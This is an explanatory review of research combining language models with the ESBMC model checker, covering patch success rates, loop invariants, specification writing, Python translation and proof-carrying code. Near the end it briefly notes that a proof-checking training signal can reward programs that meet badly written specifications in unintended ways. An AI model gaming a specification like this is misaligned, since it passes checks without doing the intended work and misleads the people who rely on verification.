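Tihanyi and colleagues evaluated ESBMC-AI with GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-3.5-Turbo. ESBMC found faults in 31,801 of 50,000 AI-written C programs. The team then took 1,337 programs with eight common kinds of fault and reviewed the patches by hand. The table shows how many passed ESBMC's check after one attempt. (The percentages follow from the paper's counts. The paper itself gives slightly lower figures for user input and addition.)

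| Fault | Programs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Index below the start of an array | 182 | 95.6% |
| Buffer overflow when reading user input | 175 | 91.4% |
| Buffer overflow when reading a file | 241 | 91.3% |
| Division by zero | 133 | 86.5% |
| Null pointer | 229 | 80.3% |
| Overflow in an addition | 73 | 71.2% |
| Forgotten memory | 187 | 48.7% |
| Index past the end of an array | 117 | 41.0% |

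Overall, 78% of the patches passed, compared with 18% to 25% for the best settings in the 2024 report. This gap does not measure how much the models improved, because several other things changed too:

- GPT-4o received the whole program, about 80 lines on average. The best GPT-3.5-Turbo results came from prompts with a single line.
- Experts wrote a separate prompt for each kind of fault. Tihanyi and colleagues warn that a general prompt would be much less accurate.
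- Many of the faults have a standard fix, such as limiting how many characters the program reads.
- The check was easier to pass. ESBMC had 10 seconds and followed each loop for only one pass, while the 2024 report allowed 300 seconds and set no fixed depth.

The human review partly makes up for the weaker check. The reviewers found that all 160 accepted patches for overflows when reading user input were correct and preserved the program's behaviour.

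The fault in the last row of the table is the closest match to the 2024 experiment, because mutated loop conditions often cause it. GPT-4o and other models often responded to such faults by adding one to a variable. In one program, the number of bytes received had to stay below 80 to fit the buffer. The patch raised this limit to 81, but still nothing enforced it, so ESBMC rejected the patch. Indexes below the start of an array were much easier to fix. They usually came from programs that read a line of text and overwrite its last character, which fails when the line is empty. Checking the length first solves the problem.

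Dantas and colleagues summarize ESBMC-AI's success rate as up to 80% for buffer overflows and pointer faults, and about 41% for deadlocks and data races. In a deadlock, parts of a program wait for each other forever. In a data race, they access the same data at the same time without coordination. The 41% figure is probably a mistake, because Tihanyi and colleagues report it for indexes past the end of an array and have no category for deadlocks or data races. Dantas and colleagues also write in a caption in their survey that the source gives no rates for concurrency faults, which include deadlocks and data races.

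The GPT-4o evaluation is more favourable to verifier feedback than the 2024 report. GPT-4o's success rate was about 31% to 37% without ESBMC's output and 80% to 90% with it. Tihanyi and colleagues give no sample size for this comparison. The higher range also leaves out the three hardest kinds of fault in the table, so some of the difference may come from comparing different faults.

A second attempt also helped in one category, raising the success rate for overflows in additions from about 70% to 88%. If a program computes (A + B) × 1000, for example, a patch that makes the addition safe may expose an overflow in the multiplication. ESBMC then reports that overflow, so the second prompt describes a new fault. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, the model seems to have kept failing on the same faults.

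### Loop invariants

A loop invariant can rule out the unreachable states that make k-induction fail on some correct programs. To be useful, it must also be strong enough to imply the desired property once the loop has ended. A verifier can check both the invariant and its strength, so a language model's suggestions need not be reliable. *LLM-Generated Invariants for Bounded Model Checking Without Loop Unrolling* (Pirzada, Bhayat and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this idea, which used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct to suggest invariants for 133 short programs with one loop each. The tool kept only the invariants that Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, could prove. ESBMC then replaced the loop with these invariants instead of unrolling it.

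The best version of this tool verified 79 programs, and its six versions together verified 101. ESBMC's k-induction verified 46 on its own, so adding a language model helped considerably. SeaHorn, the best conventional tool, verified 115 without a language model.

*Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) describes VerIbMC, a newer system from the group. It uses language models that companies can run on their own machines, which keeps their source code private. ESBMC first tries to verify the program alone. If it fails, VerIbMC generates simple comparisons between variables and constants, such as x ≥ 1, and ESBMC keeps those it can prove. The system prompts the language model for an invariant only if these are not enough.

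One of their examples shows how a partly wrong answer can still be useful. A program sets x to 1 and leaves y unknown. While x is at most 10, a loop sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x. The aim is to prove that y is below 10 at the end. The model generated two claims, that y is always 0 and that either x is 1 or x + y is 11. ESBMC rejected them together because y could have any value at the start. VerIbMC then separated them, and ESBMC proved the second. When the loop ends, x is at least 11, so x + y must be 11 and y is at most 0, which proves that y is below 10.

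With GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of five models tested, VerIbMC solved 431 of 499 problems (86%) in the best of three runs. Across all configurations, 189 problems did not require a language model. ESBMC solved 114 of these alone, and the simple comparisons solved the other 75. A further 248 needed an invariant from a model, and 62 remained unsolved. The comparisons helped weak models most. With Llama-3.1-8B, the full system solved 342 problems, while a version that relied on the model's own suggestions solved 307. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two versions solved 431 and 428, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

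Pirzada and Parsert's team also tried putting ESBMC's counterexamples into the prompt. This did not improve the results and often worsened them, especially for small models. This fits the 2024 report, in which the full counterexample was no better than a short error report. Instead of counterexamples, the final system gives the model short lists of statements that ESBMC has proved, disproved or failed to decide.

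A wrong invariant can waste time, but it cannot make a sound verifier accept a false property. Of the 431 proofs, 14 hold only if integers can grow without limit, which integers in C cannot do. The results also provide little evidence about neural network code, since most of the benchmark consists of single loops over integers and the study did not cover floating-point arithmetic.

Lemur, a 2023 system that Dantas and colleagues describe in their survey, gives the language model the broader role of breaking a verification task into parts and suggesting intermediate statements to prove. Lemur solved 107 tasks from the software verification competition, while ESBMC alone solved 68. Of 47 hard tasks, Lemur solved 25 and ESBMC solved one.

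### Specifications

In the invariant studies, someone had already written the property to prove. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes SpecVerify, which uses a language model to write it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads an English requirement and the C code, writes a more precise version of the requirement, and turns that into assertions, which are conditions in the code that ESBMC checks.

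The team tested SpecVerify on 58 requirements for nine aerospace systems from Lockheed Martin. The reported "verification accuracy" of 46.5% is the share of requirements that ESBMC finished checking, 27 of the 58. Claude produced assertions for all 58, but the solver ran out of time on most of the unfinished cases. CoCoSim, a NASA tool that relies on people to formalize the requirements, also finished 27. Nearly half of SpecVerify's 27 came from one system, a simplified autopilot.

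One of the nine systems was a small neural network with two inputs and 251 lines of code. Neither SpecVerify nor the conventional tools finished checking any of its four requirements. A better language model would not have helped, because the solver was the bottleneck. Manino and colleagues had similar trouble with the output properties of neural networks.

Comparing Claude's specifications with those that people had written gives a more useful measure of its work. The two were logically equivalent in 46 of 58 cases (79%). Some of the differences were plain mistakes, such as swapping the assertions for two requirements. Others came from the documents. One document described any difference between three redundant signals as an error, but the system was meant to take a majority vote and mark the signal that disagreed as faulty. Claude followed the document, and SpecVerify could not detect the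 problem. SpecVerify produces a readable draft of each specification that an engineer could review, but the experiment did not include this review.

The array program from earlier shows why such mistakes can go unnoticed. It should return the sum of its four elements, which is 9. Suppose a model formalizes this requirement as "the result is not negative". The four memory-safe patches returned 9, 12, 15 and 0, so ESBMC would correctly prove this property for all of them, even though only the first returns the right sum.

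People also make mistakes when they write specifications. Wang and colleagues found that the CoCoSim team had connected part of one check to the constant 0, which could hide violations for inputs above 50. SpecVerify avoided this error. It also exposed a fault that CoCoSim had missed, in code that picks the middle of three signals by choosing the value closest to their average. If one signal is about 10²⁴, rounding makes the other two appear equally far from the average, and the code can pick the wrong one. ESBMC modelled the computer's actual arithmetic, whereas CoCoSim calculated with exact fractions and so did not reproduce the rounding.

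In a 2025 seminar at the University of Manchester, Manino argued for formal methods on the condition that people first agree on an unambiguous specification. These results support that condition. The seminar abstract lists four open problems, some harder to specify than others. For compressed neural networks, a specification could limit how far the output may move from the original network's. Requirements can also be fairly precise for computing on encrypted data and for writing floating-point software without bugs. Consistent behaviour in language models is harder to specify, because someone has to decide which differently worded questions should receive the same answer. A language model could draft such a rule, but ESBMC could not check whether it was the right one.

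### Translations

ESBMC has supported C for much longer than Python, so one way to check Python code is to have a language model translate it into C. *LLM-Assisted Translation and Bounded Model Checking of Python Code*, by Shivaji, Havelund and colleagues, describes EVA, a system that does this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude also decides when to use other tools, such as type checkers and test runs. The team wrote 23 Python programs of 15 to 50 lines, each with a planted bug, and EVA found every bug.

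Only 18 of these results involved translation and ESBMC. The other five bugs were race conditions and deadlocks, which EVA found by monitoring the Python programs as they ran. The team also tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, without any tools, and it found 18 of the 23 bugs, including all five race conditions and deadlocks.

Three of Claude's five misses are debatable. The planted bugs were integer overflows, which existed only in the C version, where integers have a fixed size. Python's integers grow as needed, so Claude correctly reasoned that the programs could not overflow and contained no assertion that could fail. Without these three programs, Claude alone found 18 of 20 bugs, so EVA's advantage shrinks to two bugs.

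A translation can also hide a real bug. In Python, `a[-1]` means the last element of a list, while in C it reads memory before the start of the array. A translator that handles this difference badly could add a fault or remove one. EVA can catch an added fault by running the original program with the inputs from ESBMC's counterexample, but it can't catch a missing fault this way, because a program that passes verification produces no counterexample. For this reason, Shivaji and colleagues call their method bug hunting rather than verification of the Python code. Since every program in their benchmark had a planted bug, the results don't measure how often EVA would raise a false alarm about correct code.

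ESBMC can now read Python directly, which avoids errors introduced when a model translates the code. Dantas and colleagues report that this version found a division by zero in Ethereum's reference specification, and that the maintainers confirmed and fixed it. ESBMC does not yet support all of Python.

### The verifier's settings

If an ESBMC check runs out of time, EVA halves the loop bound, which starts at 10, and turns off some of the more computationally demanding checks. It may also suggest that Claude write simpler C code or restrict the possible inputs. Any of these changes could hide a bug.

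Before his study of language models, Manino helped build a tool that chooses ESBMC's settings for concurrent C programs, in which several threads run at once. The tool, which Wu described in *LF-checker* (2023), uses a trained machine-learning model that is not a language model. ESBMC limits how often an execution may switch between threads, because the number of possible orderings grows very quickly.

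If the limits are too generous, ESBMC may run out of time and return "unknown". If they are too strict, it may never reach the fault. If the tool then declares the program safe, it receives the competition's heaviest penalty, and in practice someone may use faulty software. A learned model can therefore cause a wrong verdict without writing any code, unless the tool checks that its search was complete.

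### Programs with proofs

Newer models can also write a program and its proof together. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, who are outside Cordeiro's group, call this "vericoding" in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025). The model receives a formal specification and must produce code that a verifier can prove correct. Models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier), 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean (a language for writing proofs). The three sets contained different problems, so the gaps are not only due to the languages. These 2025 figures probably understate what current models can do.

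This test is stricter than the 2024 repair experiment because the specification describes what the program should compute as well as what it must avoid. Deleting a line to remove a memory fault would fail the test if the deletion broke the specification.

Researchers are also training models for this kind of work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) examines whether methods that succeeded in formal mathematics carry over to verified software. A proof checker gives a clear training signal because a proof either passes or fails. But that signal also rewards programs that meet a badly written specification in unintended ways, so the quality of the specifications matters more.

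Other recent systems use language models for more of the process. In BMC-Agent, which Dantas and colleagues discuss, models write the conditions that each function must meet and judge whether a counterexample shows a real bug. The verifier checks the code against those conditions, but it cannot correct a model that dismisses a real bug as a false alarm.

In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (November 2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes the invariants, intermediate results and proofs, and revises them when verification fails. A human suggests the overall strategy and reviews the verification target, the statement that Claude is trying to prove.
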